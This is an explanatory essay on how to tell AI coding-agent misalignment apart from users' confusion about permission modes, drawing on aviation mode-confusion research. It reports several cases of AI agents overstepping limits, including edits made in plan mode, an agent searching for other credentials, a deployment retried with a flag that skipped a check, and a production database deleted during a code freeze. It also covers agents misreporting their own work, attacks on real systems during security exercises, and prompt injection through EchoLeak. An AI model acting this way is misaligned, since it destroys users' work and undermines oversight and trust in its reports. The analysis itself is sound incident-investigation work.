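# Telling agent misalignment apart from user mode confusion in AI incident reports

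## What can lie behind a report that an AI agent went rogue?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or send messages, then reads the results and chooses its next step. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) all work directly on a developer's project. People increasingly report that such an agent "went rogue", meaning that it deleted files, ignored a restriction or acted outside its task. Some of these agents did disregard what their users told them. Others stayed within their settings and instructions, but their users made the same complaint because they were wrong about what the agent was free to do.

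Much depends on the agent's permission mode, the setting that determines what it may do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a documentation page for Claude Code, lists six modes. In Manual mode, the agent reads freely and asks before most edits and commands. Bypass mode turns off nearly all checks. In plan mode, the agent studies the project and writes a proposal, and it should not change the source files until the user approves. Other companies offer similar modes. GitHub (2025), for example, added a plan mode to its Copilot assistant in several code editors and promised no code changes until the user had reviewed and approved the plan.

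An incident report is any account of an event in which an agent caused or nearly caused harm, from a social media post to a laboratory's investigation. Many reports give little detail. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) drew its reports from posts on X that included a screenshot or a link to a shared chat, often with the user's commentary on what had gone wrong. Public databases are not much better. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions and lack the agent's activity logs, which record prompts, actions and results.

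### One complaint, several histories

Suppose a user writes, "I had the agent in plan-only mode and it edited my files," and a screenshot shows the edits. Users regularly post complaints like this on Cursor's support forum, and quite different sequences of events can lead to the same complaint.

The session may have left plan mode without the user noticing. In the terminal version of Claude Code, Shift+Tab cycles through the modes, so an extra press can end plan mode without the user approving a plan. In the VS Code extension, choosing Plan applies to only one conversation, and the next one can start in a different mode. Approving a plan also changes the mode. Depending on the option the user picks, the session may continue in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Someone who approves a plan, goes to lunch and comes back with a follow-up question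 could easily still think of the session as a planning session.

Sometimes the software itself seems to switch modes. In *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input*, a Cursor user running a November 2025 version returned to their desk to find about 50 new files. In its write-up, the agent traced the files to a message telling it to implement the plan, but the user denied writing that message. Cursor's staff replied that the user's absence ruled out an accidental click, though the user could have clicked just before leaving. In another thread, *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, staff confirmed a bug that ran plans without approval, and the user there reported finding the same message without having written it. This makes the first user's account much more credible.

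It is also possible that the mode was on and correctly displayed, but nothing in the software prevented an edit. The programmer Armin Ronacher had assumed that Claude Code's plan mode made the tools read-only. When he inspected the implementation, as described in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), he found that the editing tools were still available, and the only enforcement he could see was recurring reminders in the prompt not to use them. Anthropic now describes a stricter version that blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where bypass mode is available. In those sessions, the agent is still instructed only to plan, but any edit it attempts goes through without asking the user. This may not be rare, because 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026),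 although the company doesn't report how many of those ever enter plan mode. xAI, by contrast, documents a plan mode in which the software itself rejects edits to anything except the plan file.

When only a reminder tells the agent not to edit files, whether it edits them can depend on the model. *Plan mode allows editing files still* reports that Cursor changed files in plan mode with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but not after the user switched to another model. Staff called it a bug on their side. The user had selected the right mode and was wrong only about how strictly it prevented edits. Product descriptions encourage this kind of belief. In *Codex edits files even "Chat" Mode*, a user argued that the edits had to be a bug because OpenAI's documentation recommended Chat mode for talking and planning.

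A third possibility is that the user's request was ambiguous. In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing* (2026), Paul Baumgarten describes discussing a section heading with Cursor's agent and writing "let's use it", meaning that the agent should put the heading into the plan. The agent carried out the whole plan instead. In a reminder that users have pasted into other threads, Cursor instructs the agent to change the plan if the user wants it changed and to start work if the user wants work to start, which leaves the model to judge what the user meant. Baumgarten was also surprised that edits were possible in plan mode at all, so he had a false belief about the mode as well. Staff had to ask him whether he had allowed automatic switches from plan to agent mode, because his report did not include that setting.

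In a long conversation, the agent may also have lost an earlier instruction. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, Cursor's staff told a user that the model is more likely to lose the planning constraint in a long thread and suggested starting a new chat (the user tried this, and it didn't help). The instruction's text may be gone, since agent software compacts long sessions by replacing old messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that a limit the user stated only in conversation can drop out of what auto mode's reviewing model reads. A complete log would show such a deletion. Alternatively, the text may still be there but have little effect on what the model does, which from outside looks very much like disregard.

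The agent may also have recognised the limit and gone around it, which is the explanation most readers will have in mind. Serge Matveenko, using a November 2025 version of Cursor's command-line tool, described an agent that tried to act on his corrections to a plan, failed, and kept looking for ways to edit the files. That sounds like circumvention, but Cursor's staff suspected that the software had not preserved the mode switch correctly. Matveenko could no longer easily find the prompts and error messages, and the thread closed without an answer. The wording of the error would have mattered a lot, because an agent that tries another tool after reading "not allowed in plan mode" has been told of a prohibition, while "could not write file" looks like an ordinary technical fault.

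Finally, somebody else may have steered the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a project file. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers found the flaw, and Microsoft then fixed it. A line planted in a project's documentation could similarly make an agent start editing during planning, and the user would see only that the agent made edits when it was supposed to be planning.

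### Four things to compare

These histories differ in how four things match up: the actual configuration, what the user believed, what instructions had reached the agent, and what the agent did. A screenshot usually shows only what the agent did, and what the user believed comes from their own account. The comparison for the plan-only complaint follows.

| Cause | Actual configuration | What the user believed | What had reached the agent | What the agent did |
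|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed mode change | Edits permitted | Plan mode is still on | Nothing that forbids edits | Edited within its permissions |
| Unenforced mode | Plan mode on, edits possible | The software blocks edits | A reminder not to edit | Attempted an edit, which went through |
| Ambiguous request | Plan mode on, but the agent may start work once it judges that the user wants it | "Use it" means "change the plan" | Words that can also mean "carry out the plan" | Carried out the plan |
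| Lost instruction | Plan mode on, edits possible | The agent still has the limit in view | A limit that has since dropped out or lost its effect | Edited as if there were no limit |
| Circumvention | Plan mode on, with a gap somewhere | The agent will respect the limit | A clear limit, still present | Registered the limit and found a way past it |
| Outside manipulation | Plan mode on, with a gap somewhere | Only the user's instructions count | The user's limit plus planted text | Followed the planted text |

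Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about which mode a system is in or what that mode does. The simplest case is an unnoticed mode change, where the agent's instructions and actions match the configuration and only the user's belief is wrong. With an unenforced mode, the user knows which mode is on but is wrong about what it does. The user's mistake can't fully explain this second kind of incident, because an investigator who finds that the software did not block edits still has to ask why the agent attempted one.

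The agent's instructions can also be false. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers security exercises in which the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Some of the models attacked real systems. Comparing only the user's belief with the agent's behaviour would not reveal that the instructions were false.

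A single incident can also have more than one cause. In *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed*, a Cursor user with a December 2025 version described an agent that, in plan mode, tried to install packages and delete lines from a deployed file. The user cancelled the installation, and the deletion failed because the agent lacked a password. In a later episode, files did change, and the user saw the orange PLAN button turn into a grey AGENT button without touching it. In a write-up the user requested, the agent blamed itself for making five edits despite reminders in the conversation not to edit. The user blamed a hidden mode switch triggered by some innocuous remark. The agent allowed that both its own error and a mode switch could be involved, with the edits triggering the switch.

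The explanation depends largely on whether the edits came before the mode switch. If they did, the agent acted against a reminder that was still in force, and the display changed afterwards. If the switch came first, the agent may have been working under agent-mode permissions with an outdated reminder still in its context. A log with the time of each edit and mode change would show the order, but the thread doesn't include one. The agent's confession can't replace a log, because a language model wrote it afterwards without access to Cursor's code. Within weeks the user reported a full week without a recurrence, but that doesn't reveal the cause either.

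### How far did the agent depart from the task?

Even if an investigator has established that the mode was on and that the user knew it, there are still many different things the agent may have done wrong.

Agent error is a harmful action caused by misreading, forgetting or lack of skill. For example, an agent might mistake "let's use it" for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "honest mistakes", such as treating a shared resource as a test copy.

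Overreach means going beyond the authorised scope while still pursuing the assigned task. A plan-only agent overreaches if it finds the bug and repairs it even though the reminder is in its context. Anthropic's engineers call this overeager behaviour and give examples from an internal incident log. One agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. When a deployment failed a preliminary check, another agent tried again with a flag that skipped the check. The engineers also count the deletion of remote branches "from a misinterpreted instruction" as overeager, but that sounds more like an honest mistake, so the line between overreach and error is blurry even in their account.

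In goal divergence, the agent pursues an aim other than the task. Examples from Anthropic's Alignment Science blog include protecting another model, shaping an evaluation and steering a human coworker. The plan-only agent would belong here if the user had asked for something unrelated and the agent edited the files to weaken a test that another model was about to fail.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, so it requires both a misaligned goal and concealment. An agent that edited files for its own ends and then reported that it had only planned would qualify. A false report alone is much weaker evidence of scheming, because agents misstate their own work fairly often. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found inaccurate self-reporting, which includes wrongly announcing success, in 22.58% of the breakdowns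 it studied between developers and coding agents.

### What people count as misalignment

For telling these causes apart, misalignment means an agent's disposition to act against what the people it works for want, as opposed to a mistake about the facts or the request. Knowingly overreaching can be a sign of it, and goal divergence is its narrowest form. A single incident rarely establishes a disposition. But authors use the word differently, sometimes within one company. The engineers behind Anthropic's auto mode reserve it for a model that pursues "a goal of its own" and wrote that they did not currently see this in practice. In September 2026, Anthropic's assessment of its cybersecurity incidents called Claude's actions misaligned, while stressing that the models never strayed from the exercises they had been given, in some cases tried to stop the task, and never tried to conceal evidence.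 Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report counts sycophancy as misalignment, along with "test-hardcoding", where a model writes code to fit the tests rather than solve the problem.

The widest usage takes in almost any departure from a developer's wishes. Tang and colleagues define misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, and after a second pass that discarded nearly half of the candidates they had 16,118 episodes. A single episode can carry several labels:

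| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% |
| Went beyond the stated scope | 10.20% |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.87% |

This study's count of "misaligned" sessions includes a good deal of buggy code. Counting only the episodes of overreach reduces the total from 16,118 to about 1,640. None of the seven categories describes an agent with a different aim, so the study provides no count of goal divergence. A violated constraint also doesn't show that the agent knew of the constraint and disregarded it. Of the episodes in which the agent misread the developer, 44.10% were annotated as stemming from a request that left out something important. The method also starts from the developer's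 pushback, and a developer who is mistaken about the mode will push back just as hard as one whose agent disobeyed.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues reported 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Their term covers behaviour that might be a precursor to scheming or help to explain it, including a single action against the user's intentions or a company's policy, even without concealment. A report that an agent made an edit in plan-only mode, with a convincing screenshot, could therefore count. The researchers are open about this definition, which they chose because they want early warning of behaviour that could become dangerous, but it means the total is not an estimate of how many agents schemed.

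"Going rogue" is an even looser term, and its critics disagree about what it hides. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again* that the phrase risks obscuring the human decisions behind an incident. She was discussing agents that people had built to find software exploits and then placed in flawed or permissive environments. Boran (2026), in *AI agents aren't going rogue, they're just bad at following instructions*, attributes the problem to a weakness in the agent. An investigator who applied Mitchell's view to the plan-only complaint would examine the decisions of the people who chose the configuration, while one who applied Boran's would instead examine how the agent handled its reminders.

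### Three types of factor, and a missing person

Ezell and colleagues offer the most developed scheme for sorting the causes of agent incidents. They distinguish three types of factor:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent: training data and feedback, learning methods, the standing instructions that developers supply (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools and its user.
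- Contextual factors belong to the particular use: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it.
- Cognitive errors are breakdowns in the agent's observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. The authors use the term for observable flaws in behaviour and do not assume a human-like mind.

System and contextual factors give rise to cognitive errors, which lead most directly to the incident. Most of the plan-only histories fit these types fairly well. A mode that the software fails to enforce is a scaffolding problem, "let's use it" is an unclear task, and a planted instruction is an insecure information environment. Forgetting a limit and deciding to put finishing the job above it both count as cognitive errors, so that category includes both innocent and deliberate departures. The paper's discussion of EchoLeak leaves open whether Copilot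 failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or identified them as malicious and complied anyway, because the public information was not enough to tell. The same distinction separates error from disregard in the plan-only case.

These headings have no obvious place for the user's misunderstanding. The cognitive errors are all the agent's, and the detailed list of contextual factors includes vague and conflicting instructions but not a clear instruction from someone who is wrong about the mode. When the developer pressed Shift+Tab once too often, the scaffolding worked as designed, the request was clear, and the agent did what its permissions allowed. An investigator with only these headings would be tempted to record the cognitive error "misinterpretation of user or developer intentions", which would attribute the user's mistake to the agent.

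The omission is a little odd, because Ezell and colleagues model their scheme on human factors methods such as the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which the aviation industry uses to trace accidents from organisational influences down to the unsafe acts of the people involved. In the version for agents, the AI replaces the human operator, and the person appears mainly as a source of prompts. They do note that users may have information about the permissions and accounts they gave the agent, and that the list of factors is not exhaustive.

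It seems better to record the user's false belief about the mode as a separate factor, alongside the agent's cognitive errors, and to ask separately what caused it. Sometimes the cause is a poor display, and scaffolding is the right category. Anthropic acknowledges that before version 2.1.202 of Claude Code, the tool's web and mobile apps could show the wrong mode for a remotely controlled session. But people also lose track of the mode when the display is accurate, and then there is no software defect to record.

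## How do people lose track of what an automated system is doing?

Most research on this question comes from aviation. During the 1980s, airlines began to fly "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replaced many of the dials and a flight management system could follow a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Pilots spent less time steering and more time choosing modes, entering target altitudes and speeds, and watching whether the aircraft did what they had intended. Sometimes the aircraft did something else. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reports three studies of these surprises among pilots who flew or were learning to fly the Boeing 737-300, and many later studies build on its account.

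### Mode errors and indirect mode changes

A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. On the Airbus A320, pilots set the descent through a single display that could hold either a vertical speed or an angle, depending on the mode, so two very different instructions could look almost the same. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists three flights with this mix-up. At Gatwick in 1988, the crew had programmed a three-degree path, but the aircraft was in vertical speed mode by mistake and almost landed three miles short. At San Diego in 1990, a pilot set a descent of 3,000 feet per minute instead of a 3.0-degree path, and the crew recovered only after the aircraft had gone well below its minimum altitude. The third aircraft crashed at Strasbourg in 1992. The evidence suggests that its crew selected 3,300 feet per minute instead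 of 3.3 degrees, which would have been roughly 800 feet per minute at a normal approach speed.

Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user pressed a key. Cockpit automation can also change modes without a direct command, which is called an indirect mode change. The system may change modes because the aircraft has reached a target altitude, or to keep it within a safe speed range. The change can also be a side effect of something the pilot did for another reason. The pilot can then make an error by failing to notice the change and step in.

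Sarter and Woods explain the 1990 crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore as a case of a crew losing track of the active mode. In the aircraft's open descent mode, the engines go to idle, the system holds the chosen speed by adjusting the pitch of the nose, and any altitude limits programmed for the descent no longer apply. A pilot could select this mode deliberately by choosing a lower altitude and pulling a knob. But the aircraft also entered an acquisition mode when it came within 200 feet of its target altitude, and choosing a lower altitude then activated open descent. The pilot apparently did this without realising how close the aircraft was to the old target. Someone who expects no mode change has little reason to check the mode display, and the crew discovered what had happened only ten seconds before impact.

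*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) concludes that surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator's mental model has gaps, and the system gives little feedback about what it is doing. The paper also reports that crews usually detect the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. For example, a crew might check the mode only after the aircraft has flown past the point where it should have started descending, when there may be little room to recover.

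Feedback can be weak even when the information is displayed. The main flight display marks a mode change with a temporary green box, but Boeing research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) indicates that pilots miss 30–40% of these changes.

### What Sarter and Woods found

For their first study, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. Of the pilots who replied, 45% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they didn't understand. They also described specific surprises, including 28 uncommanded mode changes. In most of these, the system switched out of vertical speed mode because a steep climb or descent had pushed the airspeed outside its target range. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically without any input from the crew. Pilots with a story to tell were probably more likely to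 reply, so the percentages may not represent all the airline's pilots, but the stories gave the researchers situations to test.

Sarter then observed ten crews during fifteen simulator sessions as they trained for the 737-300. The crews picked up routine procedures fairly quickly, but late in training they still had trouble with the same things experienced pilots had reported, such as keeping track of mode changes they hadn't commanded.

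In the third study, 20 pilots each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco that included events designed to expose particular gaps in their knowledge. Fourteen had airline experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 did poorly on each of seven harder tasks.

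One of the harder tasks was to explain how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle is still pushing the engines towards takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what it prevented. Later in the flight, the researchers cut the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display where the indicator had disappeared.

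Pilots also made the simpler mistake of entering a new target without activating a mode that would act on it, so the aircraft carried on as before. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots did this at least once. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots were communicating with the system as they would with a colleague, who would understand a new altitude as a request to go there.

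One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can get by with a few familiar methods, so gaps in their knowledge may go unnoticed for years, and surveys that ask how well they understand the system will tend to miss these gaps. The simulator study would tend to overstate how common the gaps are, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. Its sample of 20 volunteers is also small.

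### Two states that look the same

It is also possible to start with the device and look for designs that would mislead even a careful user. An analyst describes the device as a state machine, which is a list of states together with rules for which state follows each event. Write *d(s)* for what the display shows in state *s*, and *δ(s, e)* for the state that follows when event *e* occurs. Confusion is possible if there are two states, *s₁* and *s₂*, for which

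*d(s₁) = d(s₂)*, but *δ(s₁, e)* and *δ(s₂, e)* differ in a way that matters to the user.

The user sees the same display and does the same thing as before, but gets a different result. The user's mental model is a second state machine, usually much smaller than the system's. It can leave out a lot of detail as long as it keeps the distinctions that affect what the user is trying to do.

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, apply this kind of analysis to a car's cruise control, using an incident from Degani's driving, and distinguish five levels. The last column follows from their description of how the system moves between those levels.

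| Level | Cruise control | Who controls the speed | With the driver's foot off the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Driver | The car slows down |
| 2 | On, no speed set | Driver | The car slows down |
| 3 | On, speed stored, not engaged | Driver | The car slows down |
| 4 | Engaged, but the driver is overriding it with the gas pedal | Driver | The car slows to the set speed, then the cruise control takes over |
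| 5 | Engaged and active | Cruise control | The car holds the set speed |

In slow traffic, Degani turned on the cruise control (level 2) and set it to 40 miles per hour, which took the system straight to level 5. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. The cruise control was still engaged, but his foot was overriding it (level 4). He forgot it was on, and the car had no indicator to show that it was.

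At his exit, he lifted his foot off the accelerator, planning to coast down the ramp and turn slowly at the end. The car slowed as he expected until it was just below 40. Then the cruise control sped it up, and he lost control as it entered the intersection, which was luckily empty. If he had touched the brake on the way down, the system would have dropped to level 3 and the car would have kept slowing.

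Levels 2 and 4 are the two states that look alike. The switches are in the same position and the driver lifts a foot in both, but at level 4 the car later stops slowing down. Even a driver who understands the system perfectly can't tell from the controls whether it will. Degani could have worked it out if he had remembered setting the speed, but he and Andre require the display alone to be enough. That seems a reasonable standard for a design, but it means the analysis establishes only that confusion was possible. We know Degani was actually confused because he told us.

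### Searching for confusing states automatically

A cruise control is small enough to check by hand, but an autopilot has far too many combinations of modes and targets. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, therefore used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. He modeled the autopilot's rules as one state machine and a plausible version of the pilot's mental model as another. The program applies the same events to both, and whenever the mode the pilot would expect differs from the actual mode, it prints the sequence of events that led there. On a model of the MD-88's autopilot, the search found a way for the plane to miss its target altitude. Crews had already run into the same problem in a simulator.

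Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann developed a version that also accounts for the display and the user's task. They first group the machine's states by what the user needs to tell apart, which for the cruise control might be "will keep slowing" and "will speed up again". They then run the machine and the user's model together, linked only by the events the user can observe, and look for points where the user would place the machine in the wrong group. The search also finds cases where the machine can do something the user's model leaves out, or where the user expects a response the machine won't give.

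The result depends on the user model the analyst uses. A model taken from the training manual will reveal where the manual is misleading, but real users may not believe what the manual says. A display can also pass the test and still go unnoticed, like the green box in the cockpit.

### How often automation surprises pilots

Most automation surprises do no harm. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each pilot has about three a year. In 90% of the events the pilots described, the aircraft never entered an undesired state, and only one event led to damage. But these figures cover all automation surprises, and mode confusion is only one possible cause.

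Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, examined the causes of such surprises using 558 reports from 2012 in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential US database to which crews report voluntarily. They found 234 reports in which the automation had surprised the crew, and could identify the trigger in 213 of these.

| What set off the surprise | Share of 213 events |
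|---|---|
| Pilots' own actions | 66% |
| The autoflight system | 16% |
| Another aircraft system | 8% |
| The environment | 7% |
| Other | 3% |

The figure for pilots' actions is easy to misread, because in 72% of those cases something else had prompted the pilots to act, usually an instruction from air traffic control. For example, a controller would change the route, the pilots would make a mistake entering the change, and the aircraft would later turn the wrong way.

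The surprise itself was an unexpected mode change in only ten of the 234 events. Mode confusion may have been more common than that, because Trippe and Mauro coded events by what had surprised the crew. If an unnoticed mode change made the aircraft miss its altitude, the event could count as an altitude deviation. In 149 events, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed, which fits Woods and Sarter's observation about how crews detect these problems. When pilots blamed a malfunction, their reports rarely contained enough information to verify it.

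Pilots' reports probably also undercount mode confusion because it is difficult to report what one is not aware of. A team at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suggested this explanation in a 1996 review, which Gawron quotes. The team found incorrect settings in 28% of reports and lack of mode awareness in 6%, and had expected the second figure to be higher.

In about half of the 26 accidents and incidents in Gawron's table, the crew had engaged a mode by mistake, or a mode change had consequences that they didn't want. But these examples were picked to illustrate human factors problems in the cockpit, so the proportion is weak evidence of how common such problems are in flying generally. Mode confusion did outlast the early glass cockpits, since Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022) cite a 2013 FAA review that found these errors still occurring.

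### Is "mode confusion" really an explanation?

If an investigator concludes that a crew crashed because they lost track of the mode, and the only evidence is that they did the wrong thing, the conclusion redescribes the accident without explaining it. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, raise this objection to terms like "complacency" and "lack of situational awareness", which they say have "no explanatory power" and end up blaming the operator. They don't apply the objection to mode confusion, but it fits there too. For instance, Sarter and Woods's account of the Bangalore crash relies on the inference that the pilot "must not have been aware" of the aircraft's distance from its target.

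De Boer and Dekker also tested two rival models on the answers of the 200 Dutch pilots, 180 of whom had described a surprise. According to the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, operators trust the automation too much and so pay too little attention to it. Rankin, Woltjer and Field instead describe pilots who fit what they see into their current understanding of the situation until the mismatch becomes too large. De Boer and Dekker derived three pairs of predictions:

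| Question | If overtrust is the problem | If making sense of the system is the problem | What pilots answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does trust fall after a surprise? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, 9% a marked fall |
| Who discovers the surprise? | A colleague or an alert | Often the pilot | 89% discovered it themselves |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor awareness | Poor knowledge of the system | 63% named a system malfunction |

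They conclude that the sensemaking model fits better on all three. The result on trust is fairly convincing, although it relies on pilots rating their own trust afterward. The result on discovery is weaker, because the survey asked about the last time the pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and a pilot who says that has usually noticed the problem already. In Trippe and Mauro's reports, air traffic control noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same time in 20% of cases and 69% of course deviations.

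The answers about causes are the most questionable. Neither model predicted that most pilots would blame a malfunction. De Boer and Dekker reinterpret these answers as misunderstandings because certified aircraft systems rarely malfunction. They may well be right, since people use words like "malfunction" loosely. Slides from a 2021 National Academies workshop list as a type of automation failure a system that doesn't perform as the human expects. But the largest group of answers supports their model only because they reinterpreted it.

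The paper's percentages, 19% for lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems and 12% for too much trust, also appear to have different bases. The 12% is 38 of the 315 reasons that pilots gave, while the 19% appears to be a share of the 180 events. If so, pilots mentioned too much trust about as often as lack of knowledge, because 38 mentions would be 21% of the events.

A better answer to the charge of circularity is evidence of confusion that doesn't depend on the accident. Formal analysis can provide some, because levels 2 and 4 of the cruise control look alike whether or not anyone has ever driven into an intersection. Andre and Degani believe designers could use the technique to remove such flaws before a product goes on sale. Their own example doesn't prove this because it came after the incident, but the analysis doesn't use the outcome. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation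 Failure* similarly says that a taxonomy of failures may not directly improve our understanding of how to prevent them but could help testers identify hazards.

Researchers can also test what people know. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation had done something unexpected, and 178 pilots returned usable questionnaires. When an aircraft overshot the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn, 9% of the pilots gave no acceptable explanation. That figure rose to 61% for an aircraft that missed the altitude limits on a programmed descent.

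In another event, which resembled Bangalore, the pilot selected a different altitude when the aircraft was about to level off, and the aircraft didn't respond as the pilot intended. For this event, 42% of the pilots had no acceptable explanation, and flight experience made no detectable difference on any of the events. These results give an investigator reason to suspect confusion in an accident that involves the same feature, even before looking at what the crew did. The investigator still needs evidence about that crew to determine whether they were confused.

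### What carries over to AI agents

The formal test works well for permission modes because there are only a few, and the software has fixed rules for switching between them. If Claude Code shows the same plan mode label whether or not bypass mode is available to let edits through, the user is in the same position as Degani was with levels 2 and 4. Approving a plan may also switch the session to auto mode, a bit like how selecting the lower altitude at Bangalore also changed the mode.

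The language model is much harder to treat in this way. An autopilot's next action depends on its mode, targets and sensor readings, and an engineer can write down the rules. An agent's next action also depends on all the text in its context and on dispositions the model acquired in training. Nobody can list those states, and the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. A model checker could verify that the software blocks every edit in plan mode, but not that the agent will never attempt one.

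A user's mistake about the mode doesn't always fully explain an agent's surprising behavior. If an autopilot surprises a pilot and nothing was broken, the autopilot followed its rules, so the question is why the pilot expected something else. But an agent can disregard an instruction in the same session in which the user is wrong about the mode. De Boer and Dekker could treat most reported malfunctions as misunderstandings because aircraft are strictly certified. An investigator can't do the same with agents, since Cursor's staff have confirmed a bug that ran plans without approval.

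Woods and Sarter quote a joke from 1995 that defines an agent as a program with such an obscure interface that the user "must think of it as a quirky, but powerful, person". The pilots who entered a new altitude and waited for the aircraft to climb made roughly this mistake. They expected the automation to understand what they wanted, and they could correct the mistake by learning which button to press. With a language model, that expectation is partly right. Cursor's agent did try to infer what Paul Baumgarten wanted when he wrote "let's use it", but it inferred wrongly. No exact rule determines when an agent will treat a remark as an instruction to start work, so a user can know which mode is on and what it permits and still be unable to predict what the agent will do after the next message.

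## Which features of AI agents mislead users about what the agent may do?

The mode a user picks only partly determines what a coding agent may do. The software version, the folder, the settings files and the passwords stored on the machine also matter, and some limits last only as long as the message that set them stays in the conversation. The manuals for Claude Code and Codex explain most of this. They show where a careful user could easily get it wrong, but not how many users do.

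### Permission modes

Early users of Claude Code learned that it asks before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode launched as a research preview that developers had to turn on with a flag. By November 2026, Anthropic had made it the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions. Users who had saved a different starting mode in their personal settings keep it, but those who relied on the old default may wrongly believe that Claude Code still asks first. In the terminal, a notice about the change appears once, at the top of the first session it affects. After that, only the status bar shows the mode.

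The starting mode also depends on where the session begins. A team can make plan mode the default for a project, but that setting applies only to terminal sessions, not to conversations in the VS Code extension. Codex selects its starting mode by folder. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in June 2026, recommends letting Codex edit files and run commands freely in a folder under version control, and starting in read-only mode elsewhere. A user who types the same command in two folders can therefore get different permissions.

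The same key can do different things at different points in a session. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab leaves plan mode, but if the prompt to approve the plan is open, it approves the plan and Claude starts editing. A user who meant to abandon the plan would find the agent carrying it out, which is a mode error of the kind Sarter and Woods described in pilots. Approving a single shell command can also have a lasting effect, because one of the options approves the command and switches the whole session to auto mode.

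Codex splits its permissions into two settings. The sandbox mode determines what commands can touch, and the operating system enforces it. The approval policy determines when Codex has to ask. A user who treats these as a single dial from cautious to free will misread some combinations, and several labels in both products invite a wrong reading:

| Label | What it suggests | What it means |
|---|---|---|
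| "Accept edits" (Claude Code) | The agent may edit files and nothing more | It may also delete, move and copy files in the working folder without asking |
| "default" (Claude Code's settings files) | The mode in which sessions normally start | Manual mode, although sessions now normally start in auto mode |
| Read-only, approval on request (Codex) | Codex can't change anything | Codex can edit files and run commands if the user approves |
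| Approval "never" (Codex) | Codex can do anything | Codex never asks, but the sandbox still limits it unless the user has turned that off too |

### Limits in words and limits in software

The best-known case of a limit that existed only as an instruction is the Replit incident of July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which builds apps that the company then hosts. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the app's production database. Lemkin reported this on X, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite the case as one where public attention forced a company to update its agent.

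Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the deletion should never have been possible. He said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases and working on a mode for planning and chatting without changing code. Separate databases would have protected the data however the agent interpreted the freeze. A planning mode would make the freeze a setting that the software could enforce. Lemkin had been clear about what he wanted, but he may have overestimated how much protection his instructions gave him.

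Claude Code's auto mode now partly enforces limits that users state in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the model that reviews the agent's actions will block a push it would otherwise allow, and the agent can't lift the limit by deciding that a condition has been met. But the limit disappears if the message is no longer in the conversation, because the reviewing model rereads the conversation at every check rather than storing the limit as a rule. A user who sees the first push blocked could reasonably conclude that the limit is permanent. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee, because deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass mode.

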